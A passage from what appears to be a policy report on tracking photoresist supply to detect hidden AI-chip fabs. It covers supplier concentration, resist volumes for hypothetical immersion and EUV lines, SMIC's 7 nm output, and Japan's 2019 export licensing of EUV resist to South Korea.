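The gap in coverage is larger for ArF resist. If the 72.5% figure for the top four suppliers has the same basis as Tokyo Ohka Kogyo's 14.4%, a scheme that covered only those four would miss 27.5% of the ArF market. At least two companies must share that remainder, because Tokyo Ohka Kogyo ranks fourth and any company below it has less than 14.4%. There are probably more than two, though Chinese makers account for under 1% of immersion resist. Coverage would therefore be best for EUV resist, which a state without EUV scanners has no use for, and weaker for the ArF resist that its hidden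 fab would buy.

A company's nationality is also a poor guide to where its resist is made. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo's subsidiaries in Taiwan and South Korea sold ¥86.5 billion and ¥33.1 billion of products to outside customers in 2025, together about half of the group's ¥237 billion. Some of those products may have come from Japan, but both subsidiaries have their own plants. JSR's output in Belgium and the United States counts as Japanese in most market figures but never passes through a Japanese port. Japanese customs data would miss such sales, so each corporate group should have to report on all its plants worldwide.

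Market shares could also change. In its 2022 analysis *Japanese companies are likely to continue dominating the photoresist market*, UBS expected the Japanese companies to keep their technical lead until at least 2030, partly because foreign competitors were investing so little. But Tokyo Ohka Kogyo's president describes the rise of Chinese resist makers as the company's greatest immediate risk, though one that has so far appeared mainly in the older grades.

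### Resins, monomers and photoacid generators

Resist makers buy many of their ingredients from other chemical companies. These include the resin, the monomers (the small molecules that link together to form it), the photoacid generator and the solvent. Several of these suppliers are Japanese, including Toyo Gosei, which makes photoacid generators, and Osaka Organic Chemical Industry, which makes monomers for ArF resist.

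The work suits small, specialised plants. Murashige reports that resist makers are asking for smaller quantities of more varieties, made under stricter conditions. This trend is strongest in a newer type of EUV resist, in which the photoacid generator is attached to the resin chain. In an ordinary chemically amplified resist, the generator is mixed in with the resin and spreads unevenly, which blurs the pattern. To keep impurities out of the newer type, the manufacturer needs a dedicated reaction vessel for every monomer and polymer.

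There is no good public count of the companies that make ingredients for advanced resists, but they probably outnumber the resist makers. Any one ingredient of a particular resist may well have only one or two approved sources, because each additional source would need its own vessel and its own round of tests.

Tokyo Ohka Kogyo's reports contain some evidence for both views. The company arranges several suppliers for its raw materials where it can, but one of its outside directors warns that many raw materials come from abroad and that a halt at any one point would have a large effect. Its risk committee held special meetings when the closure of the Strait of Hormuz disrupted supply chains. Some of the dependence is on China. For example, Murashige says Japan relies on China for fluorite, the mineral from which chemical companies make fluorine compounds, because of cost and quality, even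 though Mexico and South Africa have relatively large reserves.

If a state secretly began making its own ArF immersion resist, records of ingredients could reveal it when records of finished resist could not. Foreign resist makers would see nothing, or perhaps a fall in orders, but foreign monomer makers might see a new customer for a molecule whose only large use is in ArF resist. More specialised ingredients would provide better evidence.

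Even good ingredient records would lead inspectors only to the resist plant, because the seller of a monomer knows which company bought it but usually not which fab will use the finished resist. Restricting ingredients could also make monitoring harder. Murashige warns that Chinese manufacturers who can no longer import resist and its raw materials may build their own supply chains, which foreign reports would not cover.

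### Why fabs rarely change resist

A fab cannot simply replace one company's ArF immersion resist with another's. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo customizes its resists for each customer. The customer states what it needs, the company prepares a sample, the customer tests it on wafers, and the company adjusts the recipe. They repeat this many times because improving one property often makes another worse.

The resist also has to be the same in every batch. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo tests finished resist on equipment comparable to its customers'. It limits impurities in its most advanced products to less than one part in a trillion, and bans click-type ballpoint pens from its clean rooms for fear of contamination. A rival would have to match the recipe and this consistency before a fab could trust its resist on valuable wafers.

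Trade accounts commonly say that qualifying an advanced resist takes six months to two years, but fabs rarely publish their own figures. Tom's Hardware's *JSR to build first Taiwan photoresist plant to co-develop advanced resists* reports that each round of samples between JSR and its Taiwanese customers can take weeks, because the samples come from Japan, the United States and Belgium. At three weeks a round, ten rounds would take about seven months. JSR's main reason for building a plant close to TSMC is to shorten this delay.

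In January 2019, TSMC noticed poor yields at Fab 14B, one of its factories in southern Taiwan. It traced the problem to a batch of resist from an established supplier. The supplier had treated one component abnormally, which caused a foreign polymer to form in the liquid. TSMC found the fault only after using the resist on a large number of wafers for its 12 nm and 16 nm processes, and it had to scrap those wafers.

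Patel gives the cost as $550 million. Early press reports gave a figure of at least 10,000 wafers, but a loss of that size suggests many more. At an assumed price of $4,000 a wafer, $550 million in lost sales would correspond to nearly 140,000 wafers. The resist would have cost a tiny fraction of that, so a fab that switches to a cheaper supplier risks far more than it could save.

Chipmakers are cautious even when a familiar supplier changes its own product. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo is developing versions of its older resists without fluorine compounds, in response to environmental concerns. It aims to match the existing products closely enough that customers can largely keep their process settings, which matters a great deal to them. This caution favours established suppliers. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo's head of sales says that a widely used resist becomes the starting point for the next generation, and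 that customers share more information with the market leader.

Proposals for tracking materials overlook how qualification could help inspectors. Before placing large orders for a new production line, a chipmaker asks for samples, sends back test results and discusses problems with the supplier's engineers. The supplier's sample records might therefore show interest in 7 nm production months before its sales figures do. Its staff would also learn something about the process from the changes the chipmaker requested.

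A state could avoid leaving this trail by copying a process it already runs openly. If a declared fab has qualified an immersion resist for 7 nm chips, a hidden line with the same scanners and settings could use the same product. The supplier would receive no new request for samples, only a larger order from an existing customer.

A government that wants AI chips for strategic reasons may also tolerate losses that TSMC would not. It could skip some of the tests, accept a poorer resist and scrap more wafers. The difficulty of switching is mainly delay and lower yield, and a state with enough time or money could accept both.

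### Metal-oxide and dry resists

Metal-oxide resists could change which companies a scheme needs to cover, at least for EUV. The metal, usually tin, absorbs EUV light more strongly than ordinary resists do. The light causes the metal compounds to link through oxygen atoms and harden, so the exposed parts stay on the wafer and the developer removes the rest. The reaction happens close to where the light arrived, so the pattern blurs less than in a chemically amplified resist, and the hardened film withstands etching well.

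Chipmakers spin the liquid form onto the wafer, like any other resist. Its leading developer is Inpria, founded in 2007 as a spin-off from Oregon State University. Inpria's early investors included TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SK hynix, as well as JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo. JSR bought the rest of the company in 2021 for $514 million, which according to Patel valued all of Inpria at $742 million before it had significant sales. Inpria makes its resist in Corvallis, Oregon, according to SEMI's *SMC 2023 speaker bio Toru Kimura*, a biography of the JSR executive who took charge of the integration.

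Larger-scale production of metal-oxide resist is only now beginning. JSR's plant in South Korea, which Tom's Hardware calls the world's first production-scale factory for this type of resist, is due to start by the end of 2026 and will supply Samsung and SK hynix. Tsai and Li report in *JSR sets up EUV photoresist plant in South Korea* that the country's industry ministry took part in the ground-breaking ceremony and promised support. Another Japanese company, Adeka, is spending ¥3.2 billion on equipment to make metal compounds for such resists. According to TrendForce, production will start in April 2028 at the earliest.

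Other resist makers are developing more than one type of resist. The Japanese company Tokyo Ohka Kogyo is working on metal-oxide resists and on resists made of small molecules instead of long polymer chains. In February 2026 it announced that it would invest in Irresistible Materials, a British developer of EUV resists, and that the two would develop products together (Irresistible Materials and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, 2026).

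Dry resist is a bigger change from earlier resists. Lam Research, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, presented it in 2020 after developing it with ASML and imec. A Lam machine feeds vapours of metal compounds, called precursors, into a chamber, where they react and leave a solid film on the wafer. After exposure, a gas removes the unwanted parts of the film. This avoids a problem with liquid developer, which can pull over the thin lines of the pattern as it drains away, especially when the lines are close together.

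Patel reported in 2021 that Lam claimed dry resist needed half the usual dose of EUV light, which would let a scanner expose wafers nearly twice as fast. Patel cautioned that Lam had compared its future product with machines already in use. Lam's competitor Tokyo Electron, the Japanese company that supplies all the machines for coating and developing conventional EUV resist, claimed a 38% lower dose for liquid metal-oxide resist with a new baking step.

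Both forms had serious drawbacks to overcome. Metal left on the wafer can cause defects, and fabs already had decades of experience with chemically amplified resist. Tokyo Electron reported 0.1 defects per square centimetre for the liquid form in 2021, or about 70 defects per layer on a 300 mm wafer (about 707 square centimetres). Patel expected a 3 nm wafer to go through more than 20 EUV exposures. Dry resist also requires new machines and a new process, and Murashige expected fabs to take a long time to master them.

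In January 2025 Lam announced that a leading memory maker had chosen dry resist for production of its most advanced chips. That September, JSR (2025) announced that JSR and its subsidiary Inpria had agreed to a cross-licence with their rival Lam, and that the companies would work together on dry resist and other new materials. Chemically amplified resist still has most of the EUV market, and chipmakers will probably adopt the new types one layer at a time, starting with the layers that have the finest patterns.

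The new types differ in what arrives at the fab, and so in who could report it.

| EUV resist | What the fab buys | Who would have to report |
|---|---|---|
| Chemically amplified | Liquid resist | Resist makers, chiefly Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, JSR and Shin-Etsu |
| Liquid metal-oxide | Liquid resist containing tin or another metal | JSR and Inpria; one step upstream, makers of metal compounds such as Adeka |
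| Dry | Precursors, which a machine in the fab turns into a film | Precursor suppliers; Lam Research for the machines |

Liquid metal-oxide resist would fit fairly easily into a reporting scheme. A resist maker supplies it in bottles, and fabs can apply it with upgraded versions of the Tokyo Electron machines they already own. The scheme would only need to cover the plants in Oregon and South Korea.

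A scheme that listed only photoresist would miss dry resist, because the fab makes the film itself instead of buying finished resist. The register would have to include the metal precursors and their suppliers. Murashige lists two suppliers that agreed to work with Lam: Entegris, an American company, and Gelest, an American subsidiary of Japan's Mitsubishi Chemical Group. The relevant records of these sales would be largely in the United States, and Japan's role would shrink.

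With dry resist, the amount of precursor should also match the number of coated wafers more closely, because depositing a film from vapour wastes much less material than spinning on a liquid. But the quantities are smaller, so a stockpile would be easier to hide. As a second check, inspectors can count Lam's machines, since a fab cannot use dry resist without them.

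## SMIC's 7 nm production and how much resist a hidden line would use

A state without EUV scanners would have to make its hidden chips with immersion lithography. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, already uses immersion scanners and multi-patterning on a large scale to make phone processors and AI chips for Huawei. Outsiders have measured these chips closely enough to estimate how much resist a similar hidden line would need.

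### SMIC's advanced output and yield

SMIC has made chips on its 7 nm-class N+2 process since 2023. It makes Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor on the successor process, N+3. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) describes N+3 as a scaled-down version of SMIC's 7 nm technology, though some observers had taken the Kirin 9030 for a 5 nm chip. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, calculated from their own measurements that N+3 fits about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, against 108 million for TSMC's comparable N6 process.

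Estimates of SMIC's advanced wafer output vary widely. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, put its capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and call the estimate conservative. In February 2026, Nikkei put China's entire output of such chips at less than 20,000 wafers a month and said the country aims to reach 100,000 in one to two years, according to ARY News' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports*. UBS estimates that China can process 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month at 28 nm, 22 nm and below, from which Tom's Hardware infers that the 7 nm lines must handle considerably fewer.

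Some of the gap may come from the difference between capacity and output, but idle machines probably don't explain most of it. SMIC as a whole ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, as James (2026) reports in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, write that the shortage of 7 nm capacity constrains Chinese AI chips more immediately than chip design does. SMIC is widely known to make 7 nm chips, yet the highest and lowest estimates for the turn of 2026 differ by at least 25,000 wafers a month.

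Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, is also uncertain. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues say SMIC's 7 nm yields are poor, partly because large AI chips are more likely to contain a defect. Tom's Hardware describes a forecast that assumes a yield below 50% for Huawei's Ascend AI chips. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report by Fedasiuk and Torres for the American Enterprise Institute, gives yields as low as 20% for the 5 nm process that SMIC is developing.

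Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, because the government told it to. Hua Hong can reportedly make 7 nm chips already and may reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. The government could presumably order a similar transfer to a secret fab, which would then start with a tested process and a list of suitable resists.

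### How many coats a wafer needs

A line's resist use is its wafer starts times the immersion coats per wafer times the volume per coat. Round figures of 10,000 wafer starts a month, 35 coats per wafer and 1 mL per coat give 350 litres a month, or 4,200 litres a year. Each input could be much higher or lower.

The American Enterprise Institute says a 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and that a fab without EUV has to double or quadruple about a dozen of them. Those layers alone would need 24 to 48 immersion exposures if double patterning always took two exposures and quadruple patterning always took four. But in self-aligned quadruple patterning, the fab exposes the resist once, doubles the pattern twice with deposited films, and needs more resist only for the cuts.

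Ahmad and Wagner's measurements allow a layer-by-layer estimate for N+3.

| Part of the chip | Pitch | Likely method | Immersion coats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor fins | about 32 nm | Quadruple patterning, then cuts | 3–4 |
| Gates | 57 nm | Double patterning, then cuts | 2–3 |
| Contacts to the transistors | – | Several masks | 3–6 |
| Lowest metal layer | 32.5 nm | Quadruple patterning, then cuts | 3–4 |
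| Next three metal layers | 38–44 nm | Double patterning, then cuts | 6–9 |
| Vias joining these metal layers | – | One to three masks per layer | 7–11 |
| Three coarser metal layers and their vias | 80–82 nm | Single exposure | 6 |
| **Total** | | | **30–43** |

The pitches come from Ahmad and Wagner, but the coat counts are estimates. The rows for contacts and vias, the vertical connections inside a chip, are the least certain. The table omits the upper metal layers, which have pitches of 128 nm or more and which a fab could print with dry ArF or KrF. Fabs also strip and recoat some wafers after mistakes, so 30 and 45 coats are reasonable low and high values.

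Inspectors could narrow this range by counting the immersion masks instead of estimating them. They could take the count from TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*, which reconstructs the complete set of N+3 masks, and the lithography used at each layer, from a Kirin chip.

### How much resist each coat takes

Almost none of the resist that a fab dispenses stays on the wafer. A film 0.1 micrometres thick on a 300 mm wafer has a volume of about 0.007 mL.

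Fabs have therefore had a strong incentive to dispense less resist. A presentation by Peterson, from a US research centre on cleaner chipmaking, gives about 5 mL per coat for the much thicker films on older 200 mm wafers. Engineers have since obtained uniform films with 0.4 to 0.5 mL of runny resist, or 0.9 to 1 mL of thicker resist. The volume needed also depends on the solvent. Kuo (2013), in *The correlation between ArF resist dispense volume and surface tension*, tested ArF resists with various solvents and two ways of wetting the wafer beforehand. For immersion resist, 0.5 to 1 mL per coat is plausible, though a careless fab would use more.

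A new production line also uses resist before it makes any chips. When fabs install a new antireflective coating, another liquid they spin onto wafers, they usually flush at least 8 to 10 litres through the filter and pipes to remove bubbles. If resist needs a similar amount, setting up ten dispensing lines would take 80 to 100 litres.

### Litres, bottles and money

Hua Hong's reported plans suggest that a small hidden line would process about 5,000 wafers a month. A large line of 20,000 wafers a month would match Nikkei's upper limit for all of China in early 2026.

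An EUV line would use less resist, because one EUV exposure can replace several immersion exposures. Patel expected more than 20 EUV exposures per wafer at 3 nm. The low case below assumes 10 exposures per wafer for a less advanced process.

| | Small immersion line | Large immersion line | Small EUV line | Large EUV line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer starts a month | 5,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
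| Coats per wafer | 30 | 45 | 10 | 20 |
| Volume per coat | 0.5 mL | 1 mL | 0.5 mL | 1 mL |
| Resist a month | 75 L | 900 L | 25 L | 400 L |
| Resist a year | 900 L | 10,800 L | 300 L | 4,800 L |
| One-gallon bottles a year | about 240 | about 2,850 | about 80 | about 1,270 |
| Cost a year at $475 a litre | $0.4 million | $5.1 million | $0.1 million | $2.3 million |

The price is Digital Today's average for EUV resist. We also use it for immersion resist, which has no comparable public figure. Resist for the large immersion line would cost only about $51 million a year even if the true price were ten times as high. The small line would need about 20 bottles a month, which would fit in a van.

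The EUV figures cover only the EUV layers. An EUV line would still need immersion resist for many of its other layers, and if it used dry resist, it would buy metal precursors instead of some or all of the bottled resist. Despite the smaller volume, its EUV resist purchases would be easier to interpret, especially in China, because the Netherlands has blocked exports of EUV scanners there since 2019.

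### How many AI chips this resist could make

The logic die in a large AI processor, the piece of silicon that does the computing, has an area of around 700 square millimetres. About 76 dies of that size fit on a 300 mm wafer. About 15 of them work if the yield is 20%, and 38 work if it is 50%.

The small line's 60,000 wafers a year would therefore produce between 900,000 and 2.3 million working dies. Huawei's target for 2026 is 1.6 million dies, according to the American Enterprise Institute. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two dies, so the small line could supply 450,000 to 1.1 million of these chips a year, and the large line 1.8 to 4.6 million.

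A fab needs little resist to make enough chips for one large AI system. To make 25,000 two-die chips, as many as OpenAI used for GPT-4, it would need 50,000 working dies, or between about 1,300 and 3,300 wafers. Those wafers would take roughly 20 to 150 litres of immersion resist, or 5 to 40 one-gallon bottles. An amount that small is unlikely to show up in any system of national accounts.

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory dies placed beside the logic die. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues considered this memory the main limit on Huawei's production. They calculated that China had obtained 13 million stacks from abroad, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs, and expected its leading memory maker, CXMT, to produce only about 2 million stacks in 2026. Those would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips, and even the small hidden line could make logic dies for more chips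 than that.

Inspectors might therefore learn more by accounting for memory than for resist. Memory stacks are discrete parts that remain in the finished product, and few chips other than AI processors use them. A state could still stockpile logic dies while it waited for memory, as Huawei did with more than 2.9 million dies that TSMC made.

### The discrepancy an inspector would have to notice

No reliable public figure exists for how much immersion resist China uses, but the number of scanners allows a rough estimate. The American Enterprise Institute says China has several hundred immersion scanners, and that a common ASML model could in theory expose 2.4 million wafers a year. If 200 scanners ran at half that rate, they would make 240 million exposures a year. Each exposure needs a coat of resist, so at 0.5 to 1 mL per coat, China would use 120,000 to 240,000 litres a year.

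The small hidden line would need 1.8 million coats a year, or 0.75% of that total. The large one would need 10.8 million, or 4.5%. These percentages don't depend on the volume per coat, as long as it is the same in hidden and declared fabs. They would be lower if more than 200 scanners were in regular use.

National import figures are too coarse to reveal the small line, which would use 150,000 coats of resist a month. The uncertainty about SMIC's output alone is 25,000 wafers a month, which at 30 coats per wafer is 750,000 coats, five times the small line's use. Ordinary growth in SMIC's capacity could also hide the line. SMIC added about 8,000 wafers a month of 300 mm capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to AnySilicon, a semiconductor industry website. If those were 28 nm wafers with 10 immersion coats each, they would add 80,000 coats a month, over half of what the small line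 would use.

The discrepancy is much larger at a single fab. A declared fab that starts 40,000 wafers a month at 28 nm would use about 400,000 coats of immersion resist a month. To supply the small hidden line as well, it would have to order 37.5% more than its own production required. Inspectors who could predict its use to within 5% would easily notice the excess.

If the state spread the orders across ten such fabs, each would need to buy only 3.75% extra, which is within the margin. But together those fabs would process 400,000 wafers a month. SMIC's total capacity is equivalent to roughly 490,000 300 mm wafers a month, and some of it is in older 200 mm fabs that don't use immersion lithography. The scheme would therefore probably involve several companies, and more people who could expose it. The large hidden line would need 45 fabs to stay within the same margin, which is hardly practical.

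Inspectors could also add up the discrepancies across fabs. If ten fabs all use slightly more resist than expected, month after month, chance is an unlikely explanation. But a shared mistake in the assumed volume per coat would produce the same pattern, so inspectors would first have to measure that volume in each fab.

Scanners are easier to count than litres of resist, but a hidden line would need few of them. If each scanner makes 1.2 million exposures a year, two could handle the small line's immersion layers and nine could handle the large line's. Chinese companies bought about 90 immersion scanners in 2024 alone, according to the American Enterprise Institute, so two missing scanners would be a small share of the national total. But each scanner is worth tens of millions of dollars and has its own service history.

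### Shelf life and reserves

Chemically amplified resist slowly changes even in a sealed bottle. Small amounts of acid can form without light and start to remove the protecting groups, and some ingredients can clump into particles. Suppliers generally tell fabs to refrigerate the resist to slow these changes, and they set an expiry date, commonly six months to a year after manufacture, depending on the product.

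A hidden line would therefore need fresh resist at least once or twice a year. With a six-month shelf life, the small immersion line would need about 450 litres, or 120 one-gallon bottles, every six months. The large one would need 5,400 litres, or about 1,430 bottles. Deliveries would have to come more often than that, because shipping and customs use up part of the shelf life.

Space would not seriously limit stockpiling. A few large refrigerators could hold a six-month supply of resist for the small line, and a modest cold room could hold the same for the large line.

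Expiry dates help inspectors most at the start of an agreement. A state could buy a large reserve of resist before reporting begins, but most of it would expire within a year. A hidden immersion line still running after that would need new deliveries, resist from a domestic maker, or a way to use expired stock.

A fab could use photoresist past its expiry date, which is when the supplier's guarantee ends. It can test an old bottle and adjust the exposure or baking to compensate for small changes, but there would be more defects. Storing the ingredients separately might also make them last longer, but the state would then need someone who could mix them to the original standard.

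A declared fab can also keep a reserve fresh indefinitely by using its oldest bottles first and replacing them. Suppose the 28 nm fab above uses 400 litres a month and keeps six months' supply, or 2,400 litres. At 1 mL per coat, the small hidden line would use 150 litres a month, so the reserve would last it 16 months by volume, but with a one-year shelf life some of the resist would expire first. Chinese fabs also have an innocent reason to hold large stocks, because Japanese suppliers have reportedly halted deliveries.

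This kind of reserve causes only one unusual increase in orders, when the fab builds it up. After that, deliveries match the fab's normal use. Inspectors would have to count the bottles in storage and check their batch numbers and dates, because resist recorded as being in reserve may already have gone to a hidden line.

### Resist for ordinary chips in an advanced line

Even a complete record of resist deliveries to SMIC might not show which chips the resist was used to make. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) describes two SMIC buildings joined by a "wafer bridge", an enclosed overhead track that carries wafers between them automatically. One building makes advanced chips and is on the Entity List, the US government's export blacklist. The other can import a wider range of equipment because SMIC says it runs only older processes.

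Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala treat the two buildings as in effect one fab. Because the buildings are physically connected, they find it implausible that the two share nothing, though they don't document any wafers crossing from one to be processed in the other. If wafers do cross, nobody has to smuggle resist into the restricted building. The supplier could deliver it to the unrestricted one, where SMIC could coat and expose the advanced wafers before sending them back. The delivery address would be accurate, but it wouldn't show an inspector that the resist was used on advanced wafers.

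The same arrangement could exist without a bridge. PXW, a Huawei-linked maker of advanced chips, is on the Entity List, but Pengjin High-Tech, across the street, is not. Another unlisted fab, Shenzhen Pensun, stands next to SMIC. Bottles of resist are also much easier to move than machines, and Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala warn that buyers can have even machines delivered to a warehouse and move them later.

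The type of resist might be weaker evidence than one would expect, because multi-patterning makes fine lines from coarse ones. According to Ahmad and Wagner, SMIC probably begins the 32 nm fins of its N+3 chips by printing temporary lines at a pitch of 128 nm. The lowest metal layer, at 32.5 nm, would start from a pitch of about 130 nm. A single immersion exposure can print lines at a pitch as small as about 80 nm, so SMIC could perhaps use the same resist for some of its most advanced layers as for 28 nm chips.

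The cuts, contacts and vias are more demanding because they are small, isolated openings that the fab has to place very accurately. A supplier may have developed a special resist for them, so inspectors trying to identify 7 nm production from product codes would do better to start with these layers than with the lines that define the node.

By early 2023, SMIC had more than a hundred deep ultraviolet scanners. SemiAnalysis calculated at the time that SMIC could use them to make well over 100,000 wafers a month at 7 nm. It argued that foreign governments couldn't tell which node each machine was used for, and therefore recommended stopping photoresist shipments altogether.

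### How outsiders discovered the advanced production

The first public proof of SMIC's 7 nm production came from a chip that anyone could buy. In 2022 TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart for paying clients, examined a processor from a MinerVa Bitcoin-mining machine and identified it as SMIC's work, as it describes in *SMIC's Next Generation Process*. In September 2023 Huawei began selling a phone with a 7 nm chip from a Chinese fab, as Grunewald and Phenicie recount. The Kirin 9030 followed in late 2025, and TechInsights again identified the process SMIC had used. SMIC had not published a roadmap for its new nodes, so the chips were an important source of evidence.

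Engineers slice through a chip and measure its transistors and wiring under an electron microscope. The dimensions reveal the node and much of the patterning method. One chip is enough to prove that a process exists, but not to show how many wafers a fab makes. Engineers also need to obtain a chip. MinerVa and Huawei sold their products to the public, but a state hiding AI chips would presumably keep them in guarded data centres.

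Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala found the Huawei-linked fabs by tracing company ownership, satellite photographs and equipment purchases rather than photoresist supplies. They estimated that the network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking machines in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. They say it took them very little time to find the neighbouring buildings in satellite photographs.

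Satellite photographs can show a new cleanroom or a bridge between two buildings, but not which node a fab produces. Equipment purchases are better evidence of what a fab could make, though many of the same machines work for both 28 nm and 7 nm chips. The evidence in this case was strong because several kinds supported the same conclusion and because Huawei's fabs were buying so much equipment. A small line with a few second-hand scanners in an existing building would stand out less.

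None of these accounts mentions resist as a clue, even though SMIC needed a steady supply of it. TechInsights worked from the chips, and the analysts of Huawei's network worked from buildings, company records and machines. If resist suppliers noticed anything unusual, it did not become public. McGuire (2025) told Congress in *Protecting the Foundation* that the US government has put 16 Chinese fabs on the Entity List after concluding that they do advanced work. The government's evidence may have included unreleased intelligence about materials.

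The SMIC case is only a weak test of resist as evidence, because no agreement required suppliers to report sales and analysts had no access to customer records. The suppliers might have been able to identify 7 nm work from SMIC's requests long before a MinerVa machine reached a laboratory.

The companies that service the scanners may know even more. McGuire says equipment makers from allied countries still keep staff at advanced Chinese fabs, including SMIC's and Huawei's, and that SMIC South has China's largest 7 nm line. The American Enterprise Institute reports that immersion scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, often from ASML's engineers. Advanced machines also send operating data back to their makers, but Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala say Chinese law prevents US companies from passing it to foreign parties.

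A service engineer sees the scanner in place and may learn how many wafers it has exposed, which would give inspectors a check on the fab's declared output. The number of exposures should also roughly match the number of resist coats. If a fab's immersion exposures and resist use were both 20% higher than its declared wafers required, the fab would have trouble blaming both on spilled or expired bottles.

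## Japan's 2019 licence requirement for EUV resist sold to South Korea

From July 2019 to March 2023, Japan required special licences for several chipmaking materials sold to South Korea, including EUV resist. The episode shows what a supplier's government can learn by examining resist sales buyer by buyer, and how quickly the buyers look for resist elsewhere. However, the buyers were well-known companies, and Japan wasn't looking for hidden fabs.

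### The measure and the reasons for it

On 1 July 2019, Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) announced stricter licensing for exports of resist, hydrogen fluoride and fluorinated polyimide to South Korea. Fabs use hydrogen fluoride to etch and clean wafers, and display makers use fluorinated polyimide in flexible screens. Exporters had been able to ship all three under bulk licences, which cover repeated shipments. From 4 July, they had to apply for individual licences, and METI would review each application.

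METI also required all applications, which its regional offices had previously handled, to go to the licensing division at headquarters, so a single office would see every proposed sale. The licence requirement also covered related technology, including know-how transferred with manufacturing equipment, according to *International Trade & Commerce* (2019), a newsletter from the law firm Baker McKenzie.

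In the same announcement, METI proposed to remove South Korea from its "white list" of countries that receive simpler export procedures. The cabinet approved the removal on 2 August.

METI gave two reasons in its press release: trust between the countries had been badly damaged, and "inappropriate" incidents had occurred in export control involving South Korea. METI did not describe the incidents.

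The South Korean government saw the licence requirement as retaliation for South Korean court rulings that ordered Japanese companies to compensate people forced to work for them during the Second World War. Japan maintained that the two countries had settled the matter decades earlier, the news agency BSS reported. At the World Trade Organization (WTO), South Korea argued that no trade rule allows export controls because of a "damage of trust", according to BSS. Takayama, in *An Update of Licensing Policies and Procedures on Export Controls*, a commentary from the Japan Institute of International Affairs, defended the measure and denied that it was protectionist.

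METI never published enough about the incidents to show whether they involved diverted resist. If they did, they would be direct evidence that supplier records can expose a hidden use. The case is therefore evidence of what a licensing office can see, but it provides hardly any evidence that the office can detect hidden uses.

Japan required individual licences only for resist that met the technical definition in its export control list, according to *Opinion on the Republic of Korea's Draft*, an August 2019 paper from CISTEC, a Japanese centre that advises companies on security export controls. The paper describes the belief that all resist needed an individual licence as a misunderstanding. Asia Economy's *Korea, Japan Resume WTO Litigation Procedure* reports that South Korean officials described the item as EUV photoresist when they revived their WTO complaint.

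### Applications, approvals and the end of the measure

Japanese exporters applying for an individual licence normally submit the sales contract, a technical description of the product, and information about the end user and the intended use. METI can also ask for a written pledge from the end user, for example not to use the goods in weapons or pass them on without permission. METI lists the documents required for resist in a separate notice, not in its July notice. It amended that separate notice, along with others, when it restored South Korea's preferred status in 2023.

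METI announced the first individual licence on 8 August 2019, five weeks after the requirement took effect. It was for photoresist, according to the news video *Japan allows first photoresist export to South Korea since month-long trade dispute*. Xinhua's *Japan allows 1st export of chemical to S Korea* (2019) quotes the trade minister, Hiroshige Seko, as saying "We don't usually disclose our decisions". He made an exception because South Korea had accused Japan of banning exports.

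Seko gave no details of the shipment, and METI published no quantity. METI had just approved the sale, so it must have known the product, the buyer and the amount, but other governments learned little more than that a sale had taken place. An AI agreement that relied on export licences would have to give inspectors access to the licence files, because public announcements would be too vague to compare with a fab's declared production.

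South Korea's request for formal consultations, dated 11 September 2019, appears in the WTO's *Japan – Measures Related to the Exportation of Products and Technology to Korea* (2019). The two governments consulted that autumn, and export control officials met in December and in March 2020.

Soon after the December meeting, METI relaxed the rule for resist alone. Exporters could now get one licence for repeated shipments to a South Korean customer with whom they had an established trade. This reduced the paperwork without hiding the buyer's identity. An AI agreement could use a similar arrangement for declared fabs, as long as suppliers also reported the volume of each delivery.

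South Korea paused its WTO complaint in November 2019 but revived it in June 2020. By then it believed it had met Japan's demands, according to Moon's *Met Japan's demands, explained 'faithfully and sufficiently'*.

The measure ended on 23 March 2023. METI again allowed exporters to ship the three materials under a special general bulk licence, which has stricter conditions for the exporter than an ordinary one, and returned the handling of applications to its regional offices. It also told exporters to keep checking end users and uses carefully under their own compliance rules. South Korea returned to the white list on 21 July.

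The return to bulk licences moved much of the checking from METI to the exporters. Their records might still contain everything an inspector needs, but the ministry would no longer see each sale before the resist left Japan.

### Which resists the control list covers

Japan's definition follows item 3.C.2 of the list kept by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that coordinate export controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. The EU and the United States use the same wavelength limits.

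The EU (2025) version, item 3C002, has two entries for resists used with light:

- positive resists "adjusted (optimised) for use at wavelengths less than 193 nm", down to and including 15 nm
- resists optimised for any wavelength below 15 nm and above 1 nm

Japan's ministerial order has the same limits in Article 6, item 19. In its 2021 version, the first entry covers positive resists optimised for wavelengths of "15 nanometers or more and less than 193 nanometers", and the second covers resists for wavelengths between 1 and 15 nm.

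The list covers resists only for wavelengths below 193 nm, so it excludes ArF resist, which is exposed at about 193.4 nm. EUV resist, exposed at 13.5 nm, falls under the second entry.

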